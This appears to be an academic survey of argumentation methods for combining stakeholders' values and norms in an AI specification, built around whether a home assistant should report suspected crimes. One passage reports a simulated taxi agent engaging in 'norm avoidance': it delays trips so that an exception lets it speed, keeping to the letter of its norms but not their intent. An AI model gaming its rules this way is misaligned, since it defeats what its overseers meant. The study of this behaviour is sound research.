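A regulator can agree that the assistant sometimes mistakes jokes for threats and still want it to report suspected crimes, because the regulator thinks safety matters more. Neither vote shares nor an attack graph can represent this view. In an attack graph, nobody can accept both the case for reporting (A) and the objection about jokes (B). Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* lets the regulator accept both by making the success of an attack depend on the values the two arguments promote.

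In a *value-based framework*, each argument promotes one value, and a ranking of the values is called an *audience*. An attack fails if the target's value ranks above the attacker's. Otherwise it succeeds, and the attacker *defeats* its target. The successful attacks form the audience's *defeat graph*, and any of Dung's semantics can be applied to it.

We can try this on the reporting example without the replies B' and C'. A promotes safety, B promotes fairness to people wrongly suspected, and C (reporting breaks a promise) promotes privacy.

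| Audience | Ranking | B defeats A? | C defeats A? | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | safety, fairness, privacy | no | no | accepted |
| Maker | fairness, privacy, safety | yes | yes | rejected |
| User | privacy, safety, fairness | no | yes | rejected |

All three accept B and C, because nothing attacks them. The regulator also accepts A, so it regards both objections as true but outweighed.

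*An Approach to Characterize Graded Entailment of Arguments through a Label-based Framework* (2019) calls an argument *objectively* accepted if every audience accepts it and *subjectively* accepted if at least one does. "Every audience" means every possible ranking, not just those that the stakeholders hold. B and C are objectively accepted, but A is only subjectively accepted because it succeeds under just the two rankings, out of six, that put safety first.

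Bench-Capon's main result is that some arguments, even some that have attackers, are acceptable however people rank the values. Suppose x attacks y, y attacks z and z attacks x, where x and y promote safety and z promotes privacy. If safety ranks higher, z's attack on x fails, so x defeats y and z is acceptable. If privacy ranks higher, y's attack on z fails, so z is still acceptable. A drafter could therefore adopt z without settling which value matters more. Dung's theory, by contrast, accepts none of the arguments in a cycle of three.

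Rankings also remove the ties that left the original reporting example undecided. In any cycle of attacks that involves more than one value, at least one attack goes from a lower-ranked value to a higher-ranked one, and that attack fails. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) rules out cycles among arguments with the same value by definition, so an audience that ranks every value has no cycles and exactly one preferred extension. The same work allows audiences to leave some values unranked, but this also affects the outcome, because attacks between unranked values succeed. Someone who can't choose between safety and privacy therefore has to reject A.

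Ranking values makes more sense for C than for B. Someone who puts safety first has a reason to tolerate more false alarms, but no reason to think that a joke is evidence of a crime. One fix is to treat "fact" as a value that every audience must rank first. B would then defeat A for everyone, and the regulator would have to argue about the error rate instead of ranking another value above the objection. Whether the regulator may set B aside therefore depends on how the drafter labels it.

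### Combining the rankings or the defeats

The regulator and the user put safety above fairness, the regulator and the maker put fairness above privacy, and the maker and the user put privacy above safety. So pairwise majority voting produces a Condorcet cycle instead of a ranking.

*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) compares two ways for a group to reach a collective defeat graph, which shows which attacks between arguments succeed. The group can combine its members' rankings of values into one and apply it to the framework, or it can vote directly on which attacks succeed. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi assume everyone agrees on the arguments and on the one value each argument promotes, which they acknowledge is restrictive.

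If the stakeholders vote on the defeats, the cycle causes no problem here. One stakeholder votes that B defeats A and two vote that C defeats A, so C defeats A and the assistant doesn't report. The majority for fairness over privacy has no effect because neither B nor C attacks the other.

Combining the rankings with the Borda rule produces a three-way tie. The rule gives a value two points for each first place and one for each second place, so safety, fairness and privacy get three points each. If the tie-breaking order puts safety first, the group accepts A, which is the opposite of the verdict the other method gives from the same three rankings.

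Combining people's rankings gives the same result as a majority vote on defeats if the number of people is odd, the pairwise majorities form a proper ranking, and the group adopts that ranking. This is because a person thinks an attack between two values succeeds exactly when they rank the attacker's value higher. Lisowski and colleagues also give an example about banning diesel cars in which the Borda rule and a majority vote on defeats produce the same graph.

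Voting on defeats can create a different problem, because the results may not fit any single ranking of values. Suppose the debate also includes a privacy argument that the company should delete recordings at once. A fairness argument attacks it, because people who are wrongly reported need the recording to contest the report. The majority ranks fairness above privacy, so this attack succeeds. But C defeats A only if privacy ranks above safety, and B fails to defeat A only if safety ranks above fairness. No ranking satisfies all three conditions. The group has settled each conflict, but it has no ranking that explains its decisions or that it can apply to a conflict it hasn't voted on.

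Lisowski and colleagues proved that no quota rule always avoids this outcome. More generally, any unanimous and independent rule that always returns a graph some ranking could produce is a dictatorship. Their proof uses three arguments that promote different values and all attack one another. Each defeat graph then corresponds to exactly one ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies. Choosing one of the submitted graphs avoids the problem but gives up independence.

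Combining the rankings always yields a defeat graph based on a single ranking, but the result can depend on preferences that make no difference to anyone's own defeat graph. Suppose the maker swaps fairness and privacy. B and C still defeat A for the maker, so nobody's own defeat graph changes. But privacy now has four Borda points, safety three and fairness two, so C defeats A whatever the tie-breaking order. If that order favours safety, the swap changes the assistant's conduct.

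By Arrow's theorem, with three or more values, only dictatorships both avoid this problem in every framework and respect unanimous rankings. However, the problem can't arise under any rule if the framework has at most two values, or if for every pair of values some argument promoting one attacks an argument promoting the other.

Lisowski and colleagues propose a compromise in which people submit their defeat graphs, and the procedure infers a ranking that would produce each graph and then combines the rankings. If the rule for combining rankings is unanimous, anonymous or independent, the procedure is too, provided the drafter fixes the values and infers everyone's ranking the same way. Stakeholders only have to say which objections they find strong enough, which is probably easier than ranking abstract values. But the maker's graph is consistent with ranking either fairness or privacy higher,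 so the method of inference may still decide whether the assistant reports.

### How much do the audiences agree?

A group may not need full agreement before it acts. In *Disagree and Commit*, Kampik and Nieves (2025) measure how close its members are to agreement. The *topic* is the set of arguments on which people want to agree. A person's satisfaction with a proposed set of arguments is the share of the topic on which the proposal matches their own extension, or the closest one if they have several. The *degree of minimal agreement* is the highest satisfaction that a single proposal can guarantee to everyone. The mean and median degrees are the highest mean and median satisfaction that a single proposal can achieve.

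With A, B and C as the topic, these are the two best proposals:

| Proposal | Regulator | Maker | User | Minimum | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 7/9 | 2/3 |
| {B, C} | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 1 |

The minimal, mean and median degrees are therefore 2/3, 8/9 and 1. If the topic is A alone, the minimal degree falls to 0, because either verdict on A contradicts someone. A drafter could therefore make a dispute look nearly settled by adding uncontested arguments to the topic.

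Kampik and Nieves also measure a value's impact by removing it from everyone's ranking and recalculating. In the reporting example, this measure doesn't distinguish between safety, fairness and privacy. Removing any one of them makes everyone reject A, because attacks between unranked values succeed. The minimal degree therefore rises to 1 in each case.

Agreement can change as people add arguments. If everyone accepts the whole topic, and no new argument attacks the sets they accept, agreement remains complete under preferred semantics. This guarantee doesn't cover new arguments that attack those sets, which are the most likely threat to an agreement.

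Kampik and Nieves also state that the minimal degree can't fall below one half when the topic has an even number of arguments, or slightly less when it has an odd number. This is true for two people, because a proposal can split their disagreements about evenly, but false for four people who each hold a different one of the four possible combinations of verdicts on two arguments, because any proposal contradicts one of them on both. Their limit on how far the minimal degree can fall relies on this claim, so the limit may not hold for larger groups.

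Kampik and Nieves also ran simulations with three agents, starting with up to ten random arguments and adding up to fifteen. The median degree was the most stable and the minimal degree the least. Agreement changed more when new arguments joined the topic, but the number of new arguments had no clear effect. They conclude that committing to a decision despite partial disagreement may be viable. But a stable median is weak reassurance for a specification, because the median degree in the reporting example is 1 even though the regulator loses on the only contested argument.

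### Averaging value systems

Another approach treats priorities as numbers and looks for the closest compromise. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed it, and Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, developed it further. A person's *value system* records how they rank the values and how far they think each option promotes each value. The method, called *ℓp-regression*, combines these two parts separately. For rankings, it chooses collective positions that minimise

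(Σ wᵢ |rᵢⱼ − rⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where rᵢⱼ is person i's position for value j, rⱼ is the collective position, wᵢ is the person's weight, and the sum runs over all people and values.

The parameter p determines how much large disagreements count. With equal weights, p = 1 gives the median and p = 2 gives the mean. As p approaches infinity, only the largest disagreement matters. Suppose nine people rank safety first and one ranks it third:

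| p | Collective position | Average disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| ∞ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. A higher p brings the result closer to the person furthest from it, but increases the average distance. For the regulator, the maker and the user, all three values tie in position 2 whatever p is, because each value is ranked first by one of them, second by another and third by the other.

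Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on the energy policy views of 795 residents of a Dutch municipality. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first among five values. At p = 2, cost-effectiveness led alone, and at p = ∞ all five tied. The results on which values support which policies were even less informative at the extremes. Every pairing of a value with a policy scored 0 at p = 1, because no majority linked any value to any policy, and 0.5 at p = ∞.

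In data from 34 European countries weighted by population, permissiveness ranked above religiosity at p = 1 and p = 2, but below it from p = 3 onward. At p = ∞, the preference for religiosity was 0.58, midway between the Czech Republic's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94. Calling this result egalitarian seems too favorable, because population had no influence on it and the other 32 countries could have held any views between those two without changing it.

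Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, object that people can rank a value equally high but mean opposite things by it. For example, two people may both put security first, while one wants widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. Averaging their rankings would keep security first, but under an interpretation that suits neither. Abia and colleagues suggest splitting such a value in two or leaving it out of the consensus. They also propose choosing the value system whose decisions differ least from those of the individuals. In the reporting example, this rules out putting safety first, since two of the three stakeholders reject A, but four possible rankings remain.

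A group could also settle on several value systems instead of one. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026), each person sets a limit on how far they will move from their own values, and people whose value systems are close enough form groups. On data from the same Dutch consultation, the strictest limit produced 45 groups, many with a single member, and a looser one produced eight. One of the eight ranked becoming a national energy supplier best, while another ranked it worst. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that individuals are much better off than under a single consensus, which is unsurprising, since smaller groups are easier to satisfy. Separate agreements can't settle a rule on reporting, because such a rule affects people outside the user's group.

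### Rankings that change with the case

All these methods give each person one ranking, but people rank values differently from case to case. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of someone who normally values freedom over safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. A user might put privacy first when the assistant detects marijuana in a teenager's room, and safety first when it hears someone planning an assault. If both arguments for reporting promote safety, a value-based framework can't represent both judgments with one ranking, because the privacy objection defeats either both arguments or neither.

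Kampik and Nieves note that several rankings can represent different perspectives within one person. That would suit a user who is torn, but this user knows what should happen in each case, so it makes more sense to split the value into protecting life and preventing minor offences. The user could then rank protecting life first, privacy second and preventing minor offences third, in a single consistent ranking. However, each split makes the ranking longer and harder to elicit, and ten values already allow more than 3.6 million rankings.

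Lera-Leri and colleagues instead define value systems for a particular context, and Abia and colleagues let the judgment of an action depend on its context. A drafter could then collect a separate ranking for each type of case. However, the assistant would have to recognise the type of each case, and it would sometimes apply the wrong ranking if it mistook jokes for threats.

People may also find it easier to judge concrete options than abstract values. The Dutch residents divided 100 points among six policies and explained their choices, and researchers inferred their rankings of values from the answers. Drafters could do the same with cases of suspected crime, but a ranking inferred from a few cases may not hold for a case that nobody considered. Dividing the cases more finely to avoid this brings the procedure closer to voting on each case separately, and makes the ranking less useful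 for guiding the assistant in new cases.

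## How would an AI system reconcile several stakeholders' norms?

Regulators and companies often provide norms, or rules about what to do in a given situation, instead of arguments or a ranking of values. The Jiminy advisor, by Liao and colleagues, is a detailed design for combining such norms. It keeps a model of each stakeholder's norms inside the device, builds arguments from them, and recommends what the device should do. If the arguments still conflict, further rules determine whose norms take priority.

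### From norms to arguments

Stakeholders can't be on call whenever a device hears something suspicious, so a knowledge engineer collects their norms in advance. The simplest way is a table in which each stakeholder marks, for every situation, whether the device should alert the authorities, alert the household or do nothing. Larger systems use three types of norm:

- A *regulative* norm creates an obligation. For example, a device that finds a threat to society must report it.
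- A *constitutive* norm classifies something. For example, being registered in Norway counts as doing business there legally.
- A *permissive* norm makes an exception. For example, a professional may break confidentiality if a client is a danger to others.

Each argument starts from observed facts and applies norms to them. Observed facts take priority over classifications and obligations. Constitutive norms take priority over regulative ones, since it would be wishful thinking to let what ought to be true override what is true. Permissive norms also take priority over regulative ones, because otherwise they couldn't make exceptions. Obligations initially have equal priority.

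As in assumption-based argumentation, contraries determine which statements count against which, and all stakeholders share one list of contraries. An argument attacks another if its conclusion is contrary to something in the other argument, and the attack succeeds unless its target has higher priority. A *moral dilemma* exists when obligations from different extensions are contrary to each other, so having several extensions isn't enough. For example, two stakeholders may disagree about whether a remark counts as blasphemy. Liao and colleagues call this a *normative conflict*, and it becomes a moral dilemma only if it leads to contrary obligations, such as calling the police and not calling them.

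In the reporting example, C' (the promise makes an exception for serious danger) would be a permissive norm and C (reporting breaks a promise) would rest on a regulative one. C' would therefore defeat C, whereas in the abstract graph they attack each other and neither has priority. The dispute over whether the assistant mistakes jokes for threats is harder to express, because the design assumes that everyone accepts the same observed facts. The maker and the regulator would have to argue about constitutive norms instead, such as whether an unchecked alarm counts as a threat.

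### The smart speaker at four levels

The main example of Liao and colleagues is a smart speaker that records its users and finds evidence of a serious threat to society. The law, the user and the maker supply six norms:

| Stakeholder | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Law | the maker made the speaker | it must comply with the law |
| Law | the maker does business legally in Norway | it must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation |
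| User | the speaker collects data | it must protect users' privacy |
| User | the speaker finds a threat | it must report the threat |
| Maker | the speaker finds a threat | it must collect data without users' permission |
| Maker | the maker is registered in Norway | this counts as doing business legally in Norway |

The list of contraries treats protecting privacy as incompatible with complying with the law, and collecting data without permission as incompatible with both privacy and the GDPR. Two further entries apply in only one direction. Protecting privacy counts against reporting, and collecting data without permission counts against complying with the law.

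The advisor looks for a dilemma at up to four levels. It can stop at the first level without one and recommend every obligation that belongs to at least one extension. Under preferred semantics, the speaker's options are:

| Level | What the advisor combines | Options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | law: comply with the law; user: protect privacy; maker: collect data |
| 2 | the stakeholders' arguments | collect data and report; or protect privacy |
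| 3 | the stakeholders' norms | comply with the law, report and comply with the GDPR; or collect data and report; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| 4 | the norms, with priorities between stakeholders | comply with the law, report and comply with the GDPR |

At level 1, every pair of stakeholders conflicts. The user has norms for both privacy and reporting. The privacy norm counts against the reporting norm, but not the reverse, so the user's own framework accepts only privacy.

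Level 2 puts all the arguments in one graph. The maker's argument for collecting data defends reporting by attacking the privacy argument. Neither option includes complying with the law, because only the privacy argument could defend legal compliance against the argument for collecting data, and privacy and legal compliance can't be in the same option.

At level 3, one argument can use norms from several stakeholders. The law requires businesses in Norway to comply with the GDPR, and the maker's constitutive norm establishes that the maker is such a business. Together, these norms form an argument against collecting data without permission, so the maker's own norm is used against its demand. The new argument also defends legal compliance, which returns as part of a third option. But combining the norms has made the disagreement worse, because all the earlier dilemmas remain and the number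 of conflicting pairs of obligations has risen from two to five.

Level 4 adds three priority rules. The law outranks the maker if the device collects data. The law outranks the user if the device finds a threat, and the user outranks the law if it doesn't. The first two rules apply here. Legal compliance now defeats privacy, which was the only objection to reporting. Legal compliance and the GDPR both defeat collecting data. That leaves one option, so the speaker reports the threat. The duty to report came from the user, but it survives because the law outranks the user on privacy.

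Pooling norms can also settle a dispute without any priorities. Liao and colleagues show this by replacing the GDPR norm with one that permits a company doing business legally in Norway not to protect users' privacy. The law's permission takes effect only when combined with the maker's constitutive norm, so it first appears at level 3. Liao and colleagues find a single extension at that level, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the threat.

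This result requires the permission to defeat both the argument for privacy and the argument for collecting data. The second defeat is hard to justify, because freedom from a duty of privacy doesn't conflict with collecting data. Without the second defeat there is still only one extension, but under it the speaker should collect data without permission and report the threat.

### The earlier version chose by values

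In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, the earlier version of the design, Liao and colleagues attached values to norms and used a ranking of those values to choose between whole extensions. Value-based frameworks instead use such a ranking to decide which attacks succeed.

In one example, a smart home detects marijuana in a teenager's room. The legal argument for calling the police promotes legality and health. The family's argument against calling them promotes health, responsibility and autonomy, and the maker's promotes privacy and the good of consumers. The teenager argues that medical use isn't illegal, but the house has observed recreational use. This leaves two preferred extensions, one for calling the police and one against.

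Liao and colleagues rank legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers and health. A ranking of single values doesn't determine which *set* of values is better, so they try two principles:

- Under the *democratic* principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks everything else, so the house calls the police.
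- Under the *elitist* principle, one set is at least as good as another if the other contains some value that ranks no higher than any value in the first. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so the result is a tie.

Under the elitist principle, stakeholders can also weaken their case by giving extra reasons. If the family hadn't mentioned health, only the legal argument would have promoted the lowest value, and the house would not have called the police. The ranking of values is the same in all three cases, so agreeing on a ranking does not settle what the house should do.

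### Who writes the priorities?

Liao and colleagues reject majority rule, and they don't want the law always to come first. They describe the priority rules as a last resort that depends on context. But a smart speaker always collects data, so the rule that puts the law above the maker when data is collected always applies. The speaker's decision to report also depends entirely on the priorities, because the first three levels didn't settle it. If the user outranked the law when there was a threat, the speaker would follow the same norms but protect privacy, comply with the GDPR and not report.

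The 2023 design takes the priority rules as given and specifies only that their source depends on the domain. In the more specific earlier version, certification authorities would supply a ranking of values when they approve a device for sale, and users might set their own for less critical systems. For a rule on reporting people to the police, a public authority would then set the priorities in a dispute to which the state is a party. Liao and colleagues acknowledged that choosing the ranking might need another layer of argumentation, which seems right, but that layer could also end in a tie.

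They also compare the problem to private international law, which determines whose law applies when a case involves several countries. But each country has its own rules for such cases, while the advisor has only one set. The comparison therefore doesn't show how stakeholders who distrust one another would agree on that set.

Even agreed priorities may not have the effect people expect. Under the published definition, an argument that uses norms from two stakeholders automatically outranks an argument that uses norms from only one of them. The GDPR argument uses norms from both the law and the maker, so it outranks the maker's argument for collecting data even if the priority rules put the maker above the law.

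Permissions are a bigger problem because they defeat obligations regardless of which stakeholder wrote either, and the priorities between stakeholders only compare arguments of the same type. Suppose the maker adds a norm that a device that collects data need not protect privacy. This would defeat the user's privacy norm from level 2 onwards, and no priority rule could restore it. Liao and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Bulygin's point that a lower authority can't prohibit what a higher authority permits, but their design lets the permission win without checking who has the higher authority.

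A priority rule may also depend on a disputed fact. If the law takes priority in life-threatening situations, a stakeholder who favours the law has a reason to classify more situations as life-threatening. To guard against this, Liao and colleagues require a stakeholder's classification to be acceptable before the advisor applies any priority it would trigger. This works if the opposing classification attacks the stakeholder's classification without being attacked in return. If the two attack each other, as "life-threatening" and "not life-threatening" normally would, preferred semantics accepts each in a different extension and the deadlock returns. In the reporting example, the maker and the regulator would still disagree about whether the assistant had overheard a threat or a joke.

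### What has to be settled in advance

The stakeholders also have to share a vocabulary and a list of contraries, and the list can matter as much as the norms. When the smart speaker has found no threat, the user outranks the law, but the list still marks privacy and legal compliance as incompatible. The advisor therefore recommends protecting privacy and complying with the GDPR, but rejects complying with the law.

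Deleting that entry from the list corrects the answer on an ordinary day but also changes the answer in an emergency. Nothing then defeats the privacy argument, which defeats the argument for reporting, so the speaker does not report the threat. A better fix is to delete the entry and also give the law its own norm that threats must be reported, so that the law conflicts with privacy only when there is a threat. Stakeholders who had each checked their own norms could easily miss the fault, because it is in the shared list.

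The norms also have to cover the situations the device will encounter. Liao and colleagues reply that legislators can't foresee everything either, and that stakeholders can amend their norms when a new problem appears. Amending norms later is reasonable for a clause about smoke alarms, but less reassuring for one about reports to the police, where the first unforeseen case may lead to an arrest.

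There is good reason to keep the stakeholders' norms separate, even if they could list the sensitive situations in advance and settle them before deployment. As Liao and colleagues explain in a later summary of the design, stakeholders change over a device's lifetime, and the advisor makes it possible to add or remove them and to see who supported which decision. But an AI specification should still let people know beforehand what the system will do. Drafters could run the advisor on every combination of facts and publish the results. The speaker's four facts give only 16 combinations, and the ordinary-day error would show up among them, but twenty facts would give more than a million.

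The method can also be slow, because the number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially from one level to the next. For urgent decisions, Liao and colleagues suggest starting at level 1 and going as far as time allows. They expect higher levels to generally give better recommendations. But a smart speaker that ran out of time at level 2 would have to choose between two options, neither of which includes complying with the law.

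An advisor that stops early can miss obligations even when there is no dilemma. If the contraries and norms are corrected as above, the stakeholders agree at level 1 on an ordinary day, and the advisor can stop there. If it does, it never builds the GDPR argument, which needs norms from both the law and the maker.

Grounded semantics is faster, but Liao and colleagues warn that it often yields empty recommendations. In the smart speaker's case, it accepts no obligations at level 2. With no obligations there can be no contrary ones, so the dilemma counts as resolved under the definitions. An advisor that stops at the first level where no dilemma remains would therefore recommend nothing.

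Some dilemmas may remain unresolved after all four levels. The advisor can then leave the device free to choose, or pass on the obligations from a largest possible group of extensions that contains no dilemma. The later summary adds a third option, a default chosen in advance. For a contested rule such as reporting, stakeholders would probably care more about that default than about most of the norms.

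### Later systems

Liao and colleagues support their design with worked examples and proofs but haven't tested it with real makers, users or regulators. They say it is still difficult to evaluate the shortcomings of any such method beyond the obvious engineering problems. A trial could at least show whether stakeholders can write norms that produce the conduct they intended. The ordinary-day case suggests this is hard even for experts.

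The most direct successor to the Jiminy advisor has been run as software, but only in simulation. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) argues that the Jiminy advisor can't be applied in its current form to agents that learn by trial and error. The advisor needs many hand-written rules and heavy computation while the device is running. It also selects actions before their consequences are known, so it may avoid a small violation now and make a worse one inevitable later. Because the device stores every stakeholder's norms, a company might have to reveal confidential agreements or leave them out.

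Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, moves the debate into training. Arguments from the stakeholders' models determine whether each norm has an exception in the agent's current situation. For example, if a norm forbids an autonomous taxi from stopping on the road, the taxi company argues for an exception for taxis, and law enforcement replies that the exception doesn't apply if there is parking nearby. The agent receives a penalty if it has broken a norm that still stands after the debate. It learns to estimate future violations separately from future rewards, and picks the action with the highest expected reward among those with the fewest expected violations.

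The developer can remove the stakeholders' models after training, which keeps them private, and reconnect them to investigate an accident. But the agent can't follow norms it wasn't trained on, so this approach loses much of the flexibility that Liao and colleagues gave as their reason for not settling everything before deployment.

π-NoCCHIO also replaces the context-dependent priorities with a fixed order of stakeholders, which it uses to break ties. If a norm's status is still undecided after that, the norm doesn't apply. A prohibition on reporting users would therefore lapse whenever the argument about it ended in deadlock, and so would a duty to report them.

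Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi in a ten-by-ten grid, with three norms and hand-written arguments for the taxi company and law enforcement. After two million training steps, the taxi earned a reward of 77 out of a possible 79 without breaking any norm. In a variant with no penalty for waiting to pick up a passenger, the taxi learned to wait until evening, when an exception for late journeys allowed it to speed. This complied with every norm as written, but presumably not with what the stakeholders had intended. Alcaraz calls it *norm avoidance*.

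Finding the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took an average of six milliseconds. This speed suggests that, at least under grounded semantics, writing the norms and recognising the facts would be harder than computing the result.

Language models could reduce the amount of writing. Alcaraz proposes using them to conduct the stakeholders' dialogues, so that the debate could include arguments that nobody had thought of at the design stage. In *ArgRE*, Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026) already use language-model agents to negotiate a system's requirements. Each agent pursues a different objective. ArgRE treats their proposals and criticisms as arguments and uses grounded and preferred semantics to determine which ones to accept. This is closer to drafting a specification than the smart speaker example is, because the agents negotiate what a system should do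 before anyone builds it. But an agent assigned to an objective such as safety doesn't represent a particular regulator, and no regulator has agreed to its concessions. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that when language models extract the arguments, the formal guarantees hold only if the extraction is accurate and complete.

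## Is argumentation harder to manipulate than voting?

People who help write a specification have a stake in the outcome, so some will be tempted to misreport their views. A procedure is strategy-proof if nobody can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting. The main result for elections is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024) gives it for rules that always pick a single winner without using chance. With three or more options, if every option can win and the rule is strategy-proof, it is a dictatorship.

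The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options. If the stakeholders in the reporting example vote by majority on whether the assistant should report, the maker and the user vote no, the regulator votes yes, and none of them could do better by voting the other way. So for a single yes-or-no clause, no argument-based procedure can be harder to manipulate than a majority vote. An argument-based procedure might be harder to manipulate when there are more options, such as reporting, alerting the household or doing nothing. In a plurality vote on those three, supporters of the least popular option may gain by voting for their second choice.

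### Lying about a verdict

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List prove a similar theorem for yes-or-no judgments on connected questions. They call a rule manipulable if someone who disagrees with the group on a question can change the group's verdict on it by submitting false judgments. If people may submit any complete and consistent set of judgments, a rule prevents manipulation exactly when it is independent (the verdict on each question depends only on the votes on that question) and monotonic (extra support for an answer never makes it lose). But when a conclusion depends on several premises, dictatorships are the only such rules that always give complete and consistent verdicts and allow either answer to every question.

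Voting on the premises isn't independent, because the verdict on reporting depends on votes about other questions. Honest votes reject both B (the assistant mistakes jokes for threats) and C (reporting breaks a promise), so the assistant reports. The maker opposes reporting because of B but thinks C is wrong. If the maker votes for C anyway, C wins a majority and the assistant doesn't report.

| | Votes for B | Votes for C | Result |
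|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | report |
| The maker falsely accepts C | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | do not report |
| The maker and the user both accept both objections | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | do not report |

Whether the maker would tell this lie depends on whether it minds committing the group to a reading of the promise that it believes is mistaken. Dietrich and List show that premise-based voting is strategy-proof for "reason-oriented" people, who care about getting the premises right, but not for "outcome-oriented" people, who care only about the conclusion. They also warn against assuming that people want the group to share their beliefs. Their example is an oil company owner who believes that emissions cause global warming but whose taxes would rise if the group agreed.

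If everyone is outcome-oriented, premise-based and conclusion-based voting give the same verdict on the conclusion in equilibrium. In the last row of the table, for example, the assistant doesn't report, just as if the stakeholders had voted on reporting alone. But the group now also gives as its reasons that the detector is unreliable and that the promise has no exception, although two of the three stakeholders disbelieve each statement. Strategic voting has therefore made the group's stated reasons false, and those reasons were the main advantage of premise-based voting over a simple ballot.

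Dietrich and List discuss several ways around their theorem. Conclusion-based voting is strategy-proof but leaves the premises undecided. A supermajority rule is also strategy-proof, and its results are always consistent if the threshold is high enough. When it takes three judgments to produce a contradiction, as in the reporting example, the threshold must exceed two-thirds. A group of three would have to be unanimous and a group of 1,000 would need 667 votes, so many questions will get no answer.

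Majority voting is also consistent and safe from manipulation if the group can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The maker, the user and the regulator can't do this, because each is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. Discussion might bring a group closer to such an arrangement, but this isn't guaranteed.

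### Lying to the three operators

The sceptical, credulous and super-credulous operators, which combine labellings without contradicting anyone, don't avoid the problem. Awad and colleagues tested them under their eight ways of measuring how close an outcome is to a person's own view:

| Operator | Measures under which lying never pays | Can a profitable lie hurt other participants? |
|---|---|---|
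| Sceptical | 2 of 8 | no |
| Credulous | none | yes |
| Super-credulous | none | yes |

The two exceptions are measures on which people compare subsets of disagreements and treat undecided as lying between in and out.

Under the sceptical operator, lies that benefit the liar also help at least one other participant and hurt none. Awad and colleagues call such lies *benevolent*. For example, one of the two stakeholders who oppose alerting the neighbours thinks only the police should be told, and the other thinks only the user should be. If both report their labellings honestly, everything is left undecided. If the first pretends to share the second's reason, the group adopts the second's exact labelling and rejects the proposal, as both wanted. The first gains that one verdict and loses nothing, provided they mind a wrong verdict no more than an undecided one.

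This works because the sceptical outcome contains only verdicts that everybody submitted, so a lie can add only verdicts that the other participants already held. The guarantee covers only participants. A lie that suits all of them can still harm people who had no part in the procedure, including most of the people a home assistant might report. The operator is also guaranteed not to contradict what anyone submits, but it can contradict what they believe. In the example, the group verdict rejects the first stakeholder's real reason.

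Lies under the other two operators can be malicious. The engineer who trusts the detector and has no view about the promise may not want the group to settle that question. If the engineer claims that the promise has no exception, this cancels the lawyer's honest view that it has one. The outcome then matches the engineer's true labelling exactly, and the lawyer loses the only verdict they cared about. Under the super-credulous operator, the lie also stops the assistant from reporting.

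In the original dispute between the maker, the user and the regulator, nobody can gain by lying under any of the three operators, but all three also leave every argument undecided. Awad and colleagues note that Rahwan and Tohmé found voting separately on each argument's label to be strategy-proof for one class of preferences. Unlike the three operators, however, such voting can reject an argument without accepting any objection to it.

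### Hiding an argument

All these lies concern a graph that everyone can see. Awad and colleagues compare the people who judge such a graph to jurors, who share the same information, and distinguish them from litigators, who choose what to put forward. Rahwan and Larson study litigators in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (2008). In their model, each participant privately holds some arguments and chooses which to reveal. A judge then computes the grounded extension of the revealed arguments.

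Suppose the victims' charity wants A (the assistant should report suspected crimes) to succeed. The user objects with B. The maker replies that the detector was accurate in trials, which attacks B. The charity knows that the trials left out teenagers, a fact that attacks the maker's reply.

| | Trials left out teenagers | Accurate in trials | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charity reveals everything | in | out | in | out |
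| The charity hides what it knows about the trials | not in the graph | in | out | in |

The charity gets its way by hiding a flaw in someone else's evidence, and that flaw is what a drafter would most want to know about. The case has the same structure as an example in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, 2009).

An argument *indirectly attacks* another if an odd number of arrows leads from the first to the second. In the example, the charity's knowledge of the trials indirectly attacks A through three arrows. Rahwan and Larson assume that participants want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible, perhaps because they lose face when one fails. They proved that participants then can't gain by being dishonest if nobody holds an argument that directly or indirectly attacks another of their own.

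They also present this condition as necessary, but their proof of necessity considers only one graph. An example in the 2009 paper shows that the condition isn't always needed. If the charity could also reveal that a person checks every alarm, which answers B separately, all its arguments would succeed whatever the others revealed, so it would have no reason to hide anything.

The 2009 paper assumes, more realistically, that each participant cares about a single *focal* argument. A participant then never gains by hiding arguments if none of their own arguments directly or indirectly attacks the focal one. *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, by Pan, Larson and Rahwan, studies the same problem for preferred semantics.

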